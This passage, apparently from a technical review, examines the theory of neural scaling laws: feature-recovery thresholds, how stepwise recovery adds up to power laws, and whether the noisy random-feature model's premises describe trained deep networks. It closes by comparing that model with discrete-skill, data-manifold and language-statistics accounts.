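Consider three such features with strengths 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, in 100 dimensions with label noise of variance 1. The error E is then much smaller than the label noise, so the thresholds are at P ≈ 1.46d/vᵢ², or about 15,000, 58,000 and 230,000 examples. Halving a feature's strength quadruples the data needed to recover it. The errors for each feature, as shares of its own variance, are:

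| Sample size P | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.025 | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 51% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 4% | 16% | 2.3% |

In the last row, each feature contributes the same error, 0.76% of the target's variance, although the features differ in strength. Estimating a direction means estimating d numbers, however strong the feature is, so a feature well above its threshold adds an error of about τ²d/P.

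Regression on fixed features would do far worse on this target. Even with a million examples and the best ridge penalty, regression on all 171,700 independent cubic polynomials in 100 variables would leave about 93% of the target's variance unexplained, because it has to estimate every coefficient separately from noisy data.

However, the thresholds apply to an ideal learner, and practical training may need much more data. For a cubic activation, Nguyen and Barbier expect known efficient algorithms to extract less than the data determine.

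The derivation is not a proof. Simulations that sample from the plausible networks agreed with it, but they started with the learnable features already in place. The agreement therefore supports the predicted overlaps and errors but not the positions of the thresholds. The abrupt jumps also require an activation function without a quadratic component. A single ReLU feature has no threshold of this kind, and a feature that takes the absolute value has a gradual transition.

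### From sharp steps to a power law

Many such steps can add up to a smooth power law. Suppose the strengths fall as vᵢ ∝ i^(−ζ), where ζ is above 1/2. (Nguyen and Barbier write β for this exponent, which is unrelated to the source exponent.) The threshold of feature i is proportional to 1/vᵢ², so it grows as i^(2ζ). With P examples, the number of learnable features is therefore

F ∝ (P/d)^(1/(2ζ)).

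The features beyond F contribute an error of Σ_{i>F} vᵢ², which is proportional to F^(1−2ζ). Substituting for F gives

E ∝ (P/d)^(−(1 − 1/(2ζ))).

The learned features add an error proportional to Fd/P, which falls with the same exponent. The steps become hard to see because successive thresholds get closer together on a logarithmic scale. For ζ = 1, the second feature needs four times as much data as the first, but the 101st needs only 2% more than the 100th.

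Once the learner has recovered all k features, more data only improves its estimates of their directions, and the error falls as 1/P. The slower power law before that point thus arises because some features are still undiscovered.

This exponent also appears in other models. For the diagonal and quadratic networks of Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, the exponent is 1 − 1/c when the target's squared coefficients fall as k^(−c), which is the same exponent with c = 2ζ. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) derives it for targets with a few hidden directions, and gives a practical algorithm, based on the eigenvectors of a matrix, that attains the best possible rates. The exponent therefore depends mainly on how quickly the strengths fall, and much less on the details of the network.

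### The best width for a given dataset

The number of learnable features F suggests how wide a trained network should be. A narrower network misses features that the data could reveal, while a wider one has spare neurons that can fit noise. The effect of ten times as much data is:

| Strength exponent ζ | Best width grows by | Error falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
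| 2 | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |

Nguyen and Barbier tested this by training ordinary networks with Adam, a standard optimiser. The teacher had 100 neurons, 200-dimensional inputs and ζ = 1. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with the teacher's full width. As the student's width increased, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to it, as the theory predicts for ζ = 1, until the best width was reached, and then rose.

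Students close to the best width also followed the predicted power laws in P, except that on the largest datasets the weakest features, about 5% of the total, remained unlearned. This may be because practical algorithms have a higher threshold or because of the training settings.

The penalty for excess width comes from training, not from a limit set by the data. The ideal learner has the teacher's full width and still does best, because it averages over all plausible directions for the features it cannot recover, so those features contribute nothing to its predictions. Better regularisation might therefore reduce the penalty.

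### Features built from other features

Deeper networks can discover features that are complicated functions of the input. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a target with two levels. Each hidden feature is a random polynomial of degree q in the inputs, and the target is a function of a weighted sum of the squares of these features. The weights aᵢ fall in absolute value as i^(−ζ).

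The target's main component has degree 2q, so a kernel that treats all directions alike needs more than d^(2q) examples. A method that first finds the hidden features needs far fewer. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues computed all the degree-q polynomials of each input, about d^q of them, and then averaged a matrix of their products, weighted by the correct outputs. With unlimited data, the leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the hidden features and the sizes of its eigenvalues are proportional to aᵢ. With P examples, the matrix also contains noise of size √(d^q/P). Feature i stands out from the noise when

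P > d^q/aᵢ²,

up to a constant. This is the earlier threshold with d replaced by d^q. For d = 100 and q = 2, the scale is 10,000 examples, compared with 100 million for a kernel.

The researchers proved that their method recovers a feature above this scale and fails well below it. The power law requires both results, because an upper limit on the required data would not rule out weak features appearing early. For ζ above 1/2 they again obtained the exponent 1 − 1/(2ζ), but proved it only when the output is exactly the weighted sum. They conjecture that it also holds for nonlinear outputs.

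In simulations with inputs of up to 800 dimensions, the features appeared in order of strength, close to the predicted sample sizes, though the steps were rounded rather than sharp. Most of these simulations used ζ = 0.4, for which the theory predicts no simple power law, so they are better evidence for the order of recovery than for the exponent. Unlike ordinary training, the method fits one layer at a time and uses the target's known structure.

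Depth can also remove the slow power law. Nguyen and Barbier extended their calculation to teachers with two hidden layers, both with widths proportional to d. The ideal learner learns nothing until P is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. It then recovers the first layer and the strongest second-layer features in a single jump. After that, the error falls as 1/P, however quickly the strengths of the second-layer features decay. The number of samples needed to estimate the first layer hides the steps in the second.

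*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026) had earlier developed the theory for teachers with several layers. Network widths are again proportional to d, and the sample size P is proportional to d², so there are roughly as many examples as weights. For one hidden layer, the theory predicts two phases, separated by a critical value of P/d². Below it, the ideal learner uses only the linear and quadratic parts of the target and recovers none of the teacher's neurons. Above it, the learner's neurons begin to align with individual neurons of the teacher, starting with the strongest. In deeper networks, the learner recovers the first layers before the later ones, which need more data.

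Barbier and colleagues compared an ideal network of 75 neurons with a random-feature model on 150-dimensional inputs. The random-feature model had higher error, even with a tuned ridge and 33,750 features, about three times the number of weights in the network. The researchers started the network close to the correct answer so that it would reach the lowest possible error. From an ordinary start, several algorithms got stuck in the earlier phase on some targets, especially when the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values. Barbier and colleagues argue that the time to leave this phase grows exponentially with d for many targets.

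A trained network may not share the ideal network's advantage. Foffano's *How AI Learns*, ICTP's account of the work, quotes Rudy Skerk, one of the researchers, as saying that the team plans to study whether the algorithms used in practice can reach the ideal performance.

### Estimating when features emerge

Exact theories of this kind are difficult to derive for each new architecture. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, proposed a simpler method that predicts only how the required sample size scales. For networks trained for a long time with noise and weight decay, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 𝓔, where e^(−𝓔) is the probability that a network with random weights matches the target. The method estimates 𝓔 for a few patterns of feature learning and takes the lowest value.

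One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers and a cubic target that depends on one direction u. If neither layer learns features, the cost is of order d³. Alternatively, M of the N neurons in the second hidden layer can specialise, which means that they all compute u·x. Each specialised neuron costs about d, and producing the target from M of them costs about N/M. The total,

Md + N/M,

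is lowest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd). For d = 100 and N = 1,000, about three neurons specialise and the cost is roughly 600, compared with a million without feature learning. Lazy learning is cheaper only when N exceeds about d⁵, which is ten billion neurons in this example.

The first hidden layer can also specialise, and this is easier when the layer's width is below about √(Nd). In experiments, the number of specialised neurons in this layer grew with its width as predicted, until specialisation moved to the second layer. Rubin and colleagues also studied an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. For one cubic target, they correctly predicted that the required sample size grows as the square root of the sequence length.

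The method's accuracy is limited by its list of patterns, and it ignores constant factors. It also describes networks at the end of very long training, so it doesn't predict how quickly features emerge. When the ridge is close to zero, the method's lower bound on the sample size can become uninformative, because a network can then fit the training data without learning the target.

### Recovery thresholds and P*

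At a recovery threshold, the learner gains a feature and its error drops. The threshold sample size P* is instead the sample size at which a network lags behind wider ones. An ideal learner has recovery thresholds but no P*, since it has no random initialisation.

Averaging the predictions of several networks can help distinguish the two. When there is too little data to identify a feature, no network learns it, so averaging cannot recover it. Beyond P*, averaging removes a large part of the error.

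How a threshold depends on width is less useful for this purpose. The sample size needed to learn a cubic target grows as √N at fixed d in the example from Rubin and colleagues, and P* also grew roughly as √N in the polynomial experiments of Atanasov and colleagues. Widening a network raises the recovery threshold, so the network needs more data to learn the target, but it also raises P*, so the network can use more data before its width limits its performance.

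## Does the model describe trained deep networks?

The noisy random-feature model is a regression on features that already exist, whereas a deep network builds its features during training. Using the model to explain a trained network's test error takes five premises:

1. A trained network makes the same predictions as regression with its final kernel.
2. The final kernel varies between initialisations, and these fluctuations average to zero and have a variance of order 1/N, where N is the width.
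3. The fluctuations act like Gaussian noise in the features, independent of the signal.
4. The matrix A, which mixes the fixed features into the network's features, behaves like a random matrix.
5. The results carry over from polynomials, squared error and gradient descent to real data, other losses and other optimisers.

### Premise 1: the final kernel reproduces the network

In the polynomial experiments, regression with the final kernel matched both the networks' average test error and their individual predictions. Atanasov and colleagues compared outputs on test inputs at widths of 177 and 1,000, with output scales of 0.1 (rich) and 20 (lazy), and the final kernel agreed with the network in all four cases. In the rich networks, the initial kernel's predictions clearly differed from the network's.

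Theory alone does not guarantee this agreement, because the earlier kernels also contribute to a network's predictions. Let X be the training inputs, y their correct outputs, and Θₜ the kernel at training time t. A network that starts with an output of zero ends with the prediction

f(x) = ∫₀^∞ Θₜ(x, X) Rₜ y dt, where Rₜ = exp(−∫₀ᵗ Θᵤ(X, X) du).

The vector Rₜy is the part of the training outputs that the network has not yet fitted at time t. (If the kernel matrices at different times do not commute, the exponential has to respect their order in time.)

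With a single training example x₁, the formula reduces to a weighted average of the predictions that the kernel at each moment would make on its own, y × Θₜ(x, x₁)/Θₜ(x₁, x₁). Each moment's weight is the share of the training error that disappears then. If the kernel ratio is 0.2 while the first half of the error disappears and 0.8 while the second half does, the network predicts 0.5y, but its final kernel predicts 0.8y. The two agree if the ratio stays constant, as it does after silent alignment, when the kernel changes only in scale.

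Experiments on images also found a match, but only at the end of training. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, and cats from dogs. At several points during training, Long used the network's current kernel in a support vector machine, a kernel method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. On the tasks where training improved the kernel substantially, most of the improvement came within a few passes through the data. The support vector machine was far more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel for much of training, and the network caught up only later.

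Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the errors of trained networks and their final kernels at different sample sizes. They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M. A network trained on P images had a similar error to its final kernel fitted to the same P images. The errors were also similar when they fitted the kernel to P new images, so the match does not depend on reusing the images that shaped the kernel.

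However, no single kernel reproduced the network's whole learning curve. The researchers measured how fast the classification error fell with P for the network and for several fixed kernels:

| Learner | Learning-curve exponent | Error reduction from ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 2.0 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 1.6 times |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 1.5 times |
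| Final kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 1.3 times |
| Final kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1.3 times |

At some sample sizes, the last two kernels do at least as well as the initial one. Training has already improved their features, but those features stop improving, whereas the network's own features get better with every increase in P. Final kernels fitted to only 500 images had lower error the more data their networks had been trained on, up to about a million images.

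A single choice of A and noise covariance can therefore describe a rich network at one sample size, but not its learning curve. The signal enlargement in the noisy random-feature model, which grows as √P, was an attempt to correct for this.

Atanasov and colleagues also cite *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) as support for the match, but that paper tested something different. Wei and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and used the networks' kernels for regression on new tasks, without first training the networks on those tasks. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 6.7%, compared with 4.3% when they trained the whole network further on the task. On photographs of food, the rates were 21.3% and 15.3%. Regression on the last layer's outputs alone was much worse, with error rates of 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.7% on the food photographs. The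 results show that pre-trained features are useful, but they don't show that a network's final kernel reproduces the network.

Even a perfect match would leave the explanation incomplete, because the noisy random-feature model relates the test error to the final kernel but does not predict that kernel, which one can measure only after training the network. The initial kernel is available before training but gives less precise information. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the alignment between the target and the initial kernel is a good guide to which tasks are harder for deep networks. This alignment ranks tasks by difficulty but does not give the error of any particular network.

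### Premise 2: the fluctuations average to zero

For very wide networks, theory supports the second premise in both lazy and rich training. The average kernel also shifts by about 1/N at width N, but Atanasov and colleagues showed that this shift should matter little beyond the threshold sample size P*. Beyond P*, it changes the error of an average over many networks by at most about N^(−3/2), while the variance is of order 1/N. At width 10,000, with constants set to 1, the shift contributes at most 0.000001 and the variance 0.0001.

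The argument requires the finite-width corrections to stay small throughout training. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this on larger tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They scaled their networks so that features move at the same rate at every width, as in the mean-field limit, and mostly trained them without repeating examples.

Early in training, sufficiently wide networks of different widths had nearly the same loss and made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. The width needed depended on the task. On CIFAR-5M, networks with 128 channels (the convolutional equivalent of neurons) behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through five million images. On ImageNet, about 512 channels were enough for four passes. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, which is within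 the range of real language models (GPT-3 had a width of 12,288).

The agreement is with an infinitely wide network that learns features, not with the fixed infinite-width kernel. When the researchers instead used the standard scaling for infinite-width kernels, wider networks learned more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the target.

Later in training, narrow networks fell behind wide ones on ImageNet and on text. Initialisation caused noticeable variance, but limited width caused a much larger bias, so a single wide network did better than the averaged predictions of an ensemble of narrow ones.

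The simplest noisy random-feature model predicts the opposite. With unlimited data, nearly all of its error from weak feature noise is initialisation variance, which averaging removes.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the average kernel's eigenfunctions. They trained very lazy networks to learn a quadratic polynomial, using new data throughout. The eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The averaged kernel reproduced the ensemble's loss curve, so the bias came from a change shared by all the networks.

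A small shift of this kind can have a large effect late in training. With unlimited data and a fixed kernel, the squared error in an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ falls as e^(−2λt). Suppose the whole target has eigenvalue 1 at infinite width, but at finite width 1% of its variance moves to an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.01. At t = 1, the finite-width error is 0.144 instead of 0.135, or 6% higher. At t = 5, it is 0.0091 instead of 0.000045, about 200 times as high. Averaging over networks does not help, because the average kernel has the same defect.

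The same analysis gave similar results for residual networks (ResNets), convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. For networks trained on CIFAR-5M, the average final kernel was slightly better at larger widths. Its eigenvalues again barely changed, but its alignment with the labels did change.

Vyas and colleagues also measured how the loss depended on width after long training on ImageNet and on text. Power laws fitted both curves well, but the exponents differed between the tasks and were far from 1. This matches the random-feature model of training by gradient descent, in which the exponent is 1 only early in training.

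When networks were trained repeatedly on 50,000 images with noise in half of the labels, some ensembles of narrow networks had lower test errors than ensembles of wider ones. This is another exception, because width would make little difference if ensembles simply recovered the infinite-width prediction.

Finally, width affects the signal as well as the noise. In 2022, Vyas and colleagues used the standard infinite-width scaling to train networks to tell odd digits from even ones in 1,000 photographs of house numbers. As the width rose to 4,096, the error of the initial kernel fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The trained network's error fell at first, then rose towards the same value from below. A random-feature model in which width only reduces noise cannot produce this rise. The signal along the target must also weaken as the width grows, because wider networks learn their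 features less in this scaling.

### Premise 3: the fluctuations act as Gaussian noise

In a real network, the part of the features that the model treats as noise is a fixed function of the input. This part can be uncorrelated with the signal and still depend on it. For example, if the signal is a standard Gaussian variable z, then z² − 1 is uncorrelated with z even though z determines it completely.

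With unlimited data this makes no difference, because the lowest error of a linear regression depends only on the variances and covariances of the features and the target. Replacing the fixed functions with Gaussian noise that has the same covariances gives the same error.

The assumed covariances matter more. Suppose the target is z, with variance 1, and a network has the features z + h and z + 2h. Here h is a fixed function of the input, uncorrelated with z and with variance 0.1. Twice the first feature minus the second equals z, so regression recovers the target exactly. If the two features instead had independent noise with variances 0.1 and 0.4, an error of 7.4% would remain however much data there was. In their comparison with networks, Atanasov and colleagues gave each eigenfunction its own independent noise. The resulting plateau depends on this choice, which they did not derive from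 a network.

With limited data, the Gaussian assumption also has to hold for the way regression generalises from a sample. Here the evidence from real networks is good. Wei and colleagues tested a classical formula that estimates the test error of ridge regression from the training data alone:

estimated test error = training error / [average of r/(r + λ̂ᵢ)]².

Here r is the ridge per example, and the λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training inputs, divided by P. The average is close to 0 when the regression fits almost every direction in the training data and close to 1 when it fits almost none. If it fits half of the directions fully and ignores the rest, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives a test error four times the training error.

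The Gaussian theory implies the same relationship between training and test error. The formula was accurate for kernels from ResNets with random weights and from ResNets with pre-trained weights, across many sample sizes and ridge strengths. Wei and colleagues proved that it holds under a condition from random matrix theory that does not require Gaussian features. They also note that in high dimensions, a part of the target that the features cannot express is indistinguishable from noise, which supports treating a complicated fixed function as random.

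However, each of these tests used one fixed kernel at a time. They support the formula for a given network's error, but they do not show that the differences between initialisations resemble independent noise.

### Premise 4: the mixing matrix is random

The formula for a given network works for any matrix A, so the distribution of A matters only for averages over initialisations. The exact solution for these averages assumes that A has independent Gaussian entries, but Atanasov and colleagues acknowledged that the true distribution for a network is generally unknown. Their comparison with networks of different widths did not use a random A.

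The assumption of independent entries is doubtful even before training, because a deep network's tangent-kernel features share neurons. Rich training makes it less accurate by correlating the layers. In the two-layer linear network that illustrated silent alignment, each neuron's input weights start in a random direction. With ten-dimensional inputs, the squared cosine of the angle between these weights and the target direction u is 0.1 on average. After alignment, almost every neuron's input weights point along u or directly away from it, and their size matches that of the neuron's second-layer weight.

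Results on pre-trained image networks also suggest that learned features differ systematically from random ones. Wei and colleagues found that the kernels of pre-trained networks generalise better than those of random networks, even though the pre-trained kernels' eigenvalues decay more slowly. For the random targets in the solvable models, slower decay gives a worse learning curve. Pre-trained networks do better because more of the target lies along their leading eigenfunctions. A matrix A drawn independently of the target would not produce this alignment.

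Atanasov and colleagues suggested that a future theory could use a network's architecture to constrain the distribution of A. Until such a theory exists, this premise is mainly a mathematical convenience when applied to rich networks.

### Premise 5: other data, losses and optimisers

In the most direct test on real data, Atanasov and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. They used ResNets of width 64, the Adam optimiser and output scales from 0.001 to 1. At each sample size they drew five training sets and trained 20 networks on each. The data, architecture and optimiser differed from those in the polynomial experiments, but the loss was still squared error.

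Lazy networks followed the pattern of the polynomial experiments and gained more from averaging than rich ones, although ensembles of rich networks had the lowest errors. The variance of rich networks was the exception, eventually falling as P grew instead of levelling off.

Falling variance means that a fixed noise level of order 1/N is wrong for these networks. It does not rule out every random-feature model, because variance also falls on easy targets in the version without additive noise. The variance may fall because more data improves the alignment of rich kernels and makes them more alike, but the experiment did not test this.

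In the dog and horse experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the network had a larger learning-curve exponent than the infinite-width kernel in every variation they tried. The network's exponent was 0.276 at width 16 and 0.279 at width 1,024. Changing the learning rate, removing momentum (which carries over part of each step to the next), using all the data in each step, or training to the end instead of stopping early gave values between 0.262 and 0.333. The kernel's exponent stayed at about 0.21 to 0.22. At these widths, ordinary networks are therefore far from the lazy regime, and the lazy learning curve underestimates the benefit of more data.

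#### Spectral tests on language models

For large networks, calculating the whole kernel is usually too expensive. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) introduced a cheaper measurement called the spectral position. It is the average share of the kernel's total strength held by the eigenfunctions that the network is currently learning:

spectral position = Σₖ gₖ² × λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ,

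where gₖ² is the share of the loss gradient (the direction in which the outputs should change) that lies along eigenfunction k. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the spectral position is 0.5 when the gradient is split equally between the two eigenfunctions. Once the network has learned the first, it drops to about 0.01. One can calculate the same number from the sizes of gradients alone, without constructing the kernel.

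The researchers trained models with the Llama 2 language-model architecture on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but continued to fall in larger ones, which also reached lower losses.

This agrees with random-feature models, in which a larger model can learn more of the weak eigenfunctions. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers trained image classifiers with a scaling that keeps the rate of feature learning equal across widths. But a larger model could have a lower spectral position only because its kernel spreads its strength over more eigenfunctions. A kernel with n equal eigenvalues has a spectral position of 1/n, whatever the network is learning.

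The experiments also show limits of fixed features. When only the last layer was trained, pre-trained features led to lower spectral positions than random ones. The kernel's total strength grew during training in networks with all layers trained, which offset about a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position, but it stayed constant in networks with frozen random features. These measurements concern which eigenfunctions a model learns and do not test the error plateau or the threshold P*.

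#### Losses other than squared error

The exact solution of the noisy random-feature model assumes squared error, but most classifiers and language models minimise a loss based on the probability of the correct answer. Long used a support vector machine for the kernel tests partly because earlier theory had shown that, under certain conditions, a classifier trained to convergence is equivalent to a support vector machine with the final kernel. The final kernel may therefore remain useful under other losses. The test-error formula does not carry over in the same way, because support vector machines and ridge regression choose different weights.

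#### The effect of the optimiser

Changing the optimiser can alter measured scaling even when the features stay fixed. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained random-feature models with between 25 and 5,000 features and fitted a power law to the error of those with at least 200. The inputs had power-law variances with capacity exponent a. The fitted exponents for the feature count K were:

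| Optimiser | a = 1.25 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Simplified AdamW | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Simplified Muon | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

Gradient descent is slow to learn directions with small variance. The natural gradient rescales each step so that all directions are learned at the same rate, and Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, partly evens out the rates. The advantage over gradient descent is larger when the variances fall steeply. For a = 2, doubling K reduces the error by about 8% with gradient descent and 20% with the natural gradient.

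Unfinished training could explain much of this, though Ramani and Jain interpret it as a change in the scaling law itself. They stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, whereas their natural-gradient method solved the regression directly. With fewer features than examples, gradient descent would reach the same solution if it ran for long enough. The exponents therefore describe a fixed amount of training, as in the earlier results on training time.

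Evidence from language models does not show the growing advantage that a better exponent would produce. Ramani and Jain cite one study in which Muon and similar optimisers kept a compute advantage of about 1.4 times in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In another, the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

### The premises compared

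The evidence for each premise depends on the type of network and the stage of training:

| Premise | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The final kernel reproduces the network | Polynomial tasks at the widths and output scales tested; several image classifiers at the end of training | Image classifiers partway through training; learning curves of rich networks, if one kernel has to fit every sample size |
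| 2. Fluctuations average to zero, with variance 1/N | Very wide networks with a fixed training time | Narrower networks late in training on ImageNet and text, where bias exceeds variance |
| 3. Fluctuations act as independent Gaussian noise | Gaussian error formulas work for regression on individual ResNet kernels | Features with shared nonlinear parts, which regression can cancel; no direct test across initialisations |
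| 4. The mixing matrix A is random | Solvable models with independent random features | Rich networks, where training aligns the layers with the target and each other |
| 5. The results carry over to real tasks | Early onset of initialisation variance in lazy ResNets; larger language models appear to learn weaker eigenfunctions | Falling variance in rich ResNets; faster learning curves than the kernel's; exponents that depend on the optimiser when training time is limited |

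## What a matching power law explains

Several premises of the noisy random-feature model fail for trained deep networks, yet its learning curves often resemble theirs. How much a resemblance explains depends on what the theory had to get right:

- Reproducing a shape means that the model gives a similar curve after someone has chosen its free parameters.
- Predicting an exponent means that quantities measured independently of the learning curve fix its slope.
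- Predicting an intervention means that the theory gives the effect of changing the data, the network or the training before anyone makes the change.

A matching power law is weak evidence for any one mechanism, because many mechanisms produce power laws. Measured exponents are also less certain than they look. A language model's loss approaches a floor L₀, because text can't be predicted perfectly. If only the part above the floor follows a power law, the slope of the total loss L on log-log axes is the true exponent times (L − L₀)/L. When the floor makes up 80% of the loss, a true exponent of 0.5 appears as a slope of 0.1. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that including a floor nearly doubled the exponent.

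### How far the earlier results go

The theory does more than match the shape of the √N law for the threshold P*, because the infinite-width kernel fixes b = 2 for the polynomial targets before any training. However, Atanasov and colleagues tested the law only at that value of b. The theory also correctly predicts that one intervention, averaging lazy networks, brings their error close to the infinite-width error. For the signal that grows as √P, the theory only reproduces the shape.

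Confirming the variance-limited exponent of 1 for width does not favour random features over other theories with a smooth infinite-width limit. The data-dependent exponents are more specific but hard to test on language models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no framework can yet reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings.

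The feature-learning exponent 2β/(1 + β) has the best support. Bordelon and colleagues calculated it from the initial kernel, and it changed as predicted when they changed the target or the activation function. However, the prediction eventually failed on CIFAR-5M.

### Power laws inherited from the data

In the random-feature account, the loss follows a power law because the variances of the data's features do. Other theories also assume a power law in the data, but in a property other than these variances.

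*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that prediction requires many discrete skills, such as continuing a numbered list, each of which a network either has or lacks. The probability that a random example requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+q)). If a network has learned the n most common skills, its loss above the floor is proportional to n^(−q). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is q. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, n grows as P^(1/(1+q)), where P is the number of training examples, and the exponent for data is q/(1+q). For q = 0.4, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss above the floor by a factor of 2.5, and ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of 1.9.

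The basic random-feature model with a random target has equal exponents for features and data. But unequal exponents do not show which model explains the scaling, because the sparse-feature model of Sous and Winer gives the same unequal pair, a − 1 and (a − 1)/a, if rare features are as large as common ones when they occur.

Sudden learning is a more distinctive prediction of the discrete-skill account, in which each skill appears all at once. In kernel regression with a fixed effective ridge, by contrast, reducing the unlearned share of an eigenfunction from 80% to 20% takes about ten times as much data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Performance on each subtask improved abruptly at its own scale, and the average loss followed a power law.

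The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of one model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The exponent expected from the scaling curve was 1.08, or around 1.15 if the fit includes a floor, and the test is too imprecise to distinguish these values. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the discrete-skills model gives accurate exponents for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

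In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) attribute the exponent to the dimension of the data. They argue that a network divides a d-dimensional surface of data into regions, and that more parameters make the regions smaller. With ReLU neurons, the loss then falls as the number of parameters to the power of about −4/d. Bahri and colleagues tested the corresponding 4/d rule for the amount of data.

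Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that this would be a tautology on real data without an independent measurement of d, because one could always choose a d that fits the curve. They therefore estimated d from the distances between neighbouring examples in a network's last hidden layer. The rule worked well for networks trained to imitate other networks. For a GPT-type language model, the scaling exponent implied a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because loss can fall faster than the rule predicts when the target has a simple structure. In that case, the rule gives only a lower limit on the exponent.

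The geometric theory and the random-feature account make different predictions when the target is a sum of functions of separate inputs. Suppose there are three functions of four inputs each. A network can learn them separately, so the geometric theory predicts an exponent of 4/4 = 1 instead of 4/12 = 0.33. A fixed kernel that treats all twelve inputs alike cannot use this separation, so random features should improve more slowly. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed that the exponent for networks depends on the largest dimension among the separate functions rather than the total.

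Both theories may be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives discrete-skill scaling and geometric scaling as limiting cases of one model. In that model, the slower of the two improvements limits the loss.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Other theories rely on the hierarchical structure of data. In a simple model of language, words form phrases and phrases form sentences, so distant words are related through the levels above them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) turns this idea into a prediction for real text that needs no explicit model of the hierarchy.

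They used two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−v). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor roughly as n^(−u). With P training tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√P, so real correlations are detectable only up to a distance

n* ∝ P^(1/(2v)).

If the model makes good use of the context up to n* and none beyond it, the loss above the floor is proportional to n*^(−u), or

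P^(−u/(2v)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, u = 0.325 and v = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With ten times as much text, the usable context should become 3.7 times as long, and the loss above the floor should fall by a factor of 1.5. For Wikipedia articles, u = 0.265 and v = 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the learning curves of transformers, without any parameter fitted to those curves. The theory also correctly predicts how learning curves for different context lengths line up after rescaling.

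This is a real prediction of an exponent, with two qualifications. Nobody can measure u by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained language models. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that u is a property of the text, but the estimate still depends on training. The usable context in these experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models handle 100,000 or more.

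The theory and the random-feature account predict different results if a kernel replaces the transformer. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods to fail at this because the number of possible contexts grows too fast, so they expect kernels to have much worse exponents on the same text. They did not train kernels to check, but earlier work found that kernels and shallow networks struggle even with simple artificial grammars.

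### Power laws without power laws in the data

Maloney and colleagues concluded from their model that scaling laws require data with a power-law spectrum. Barkeshli and colleagues found a counterexample by training small transformers on random walks. Each step followed a randomly chosen link in a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and neither the points nor the links had power-law frequencies. The loss above the floor still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The power law in data is the less surprising of the two, because even a simple table of step counts has an excess loss that falls as 1/P.

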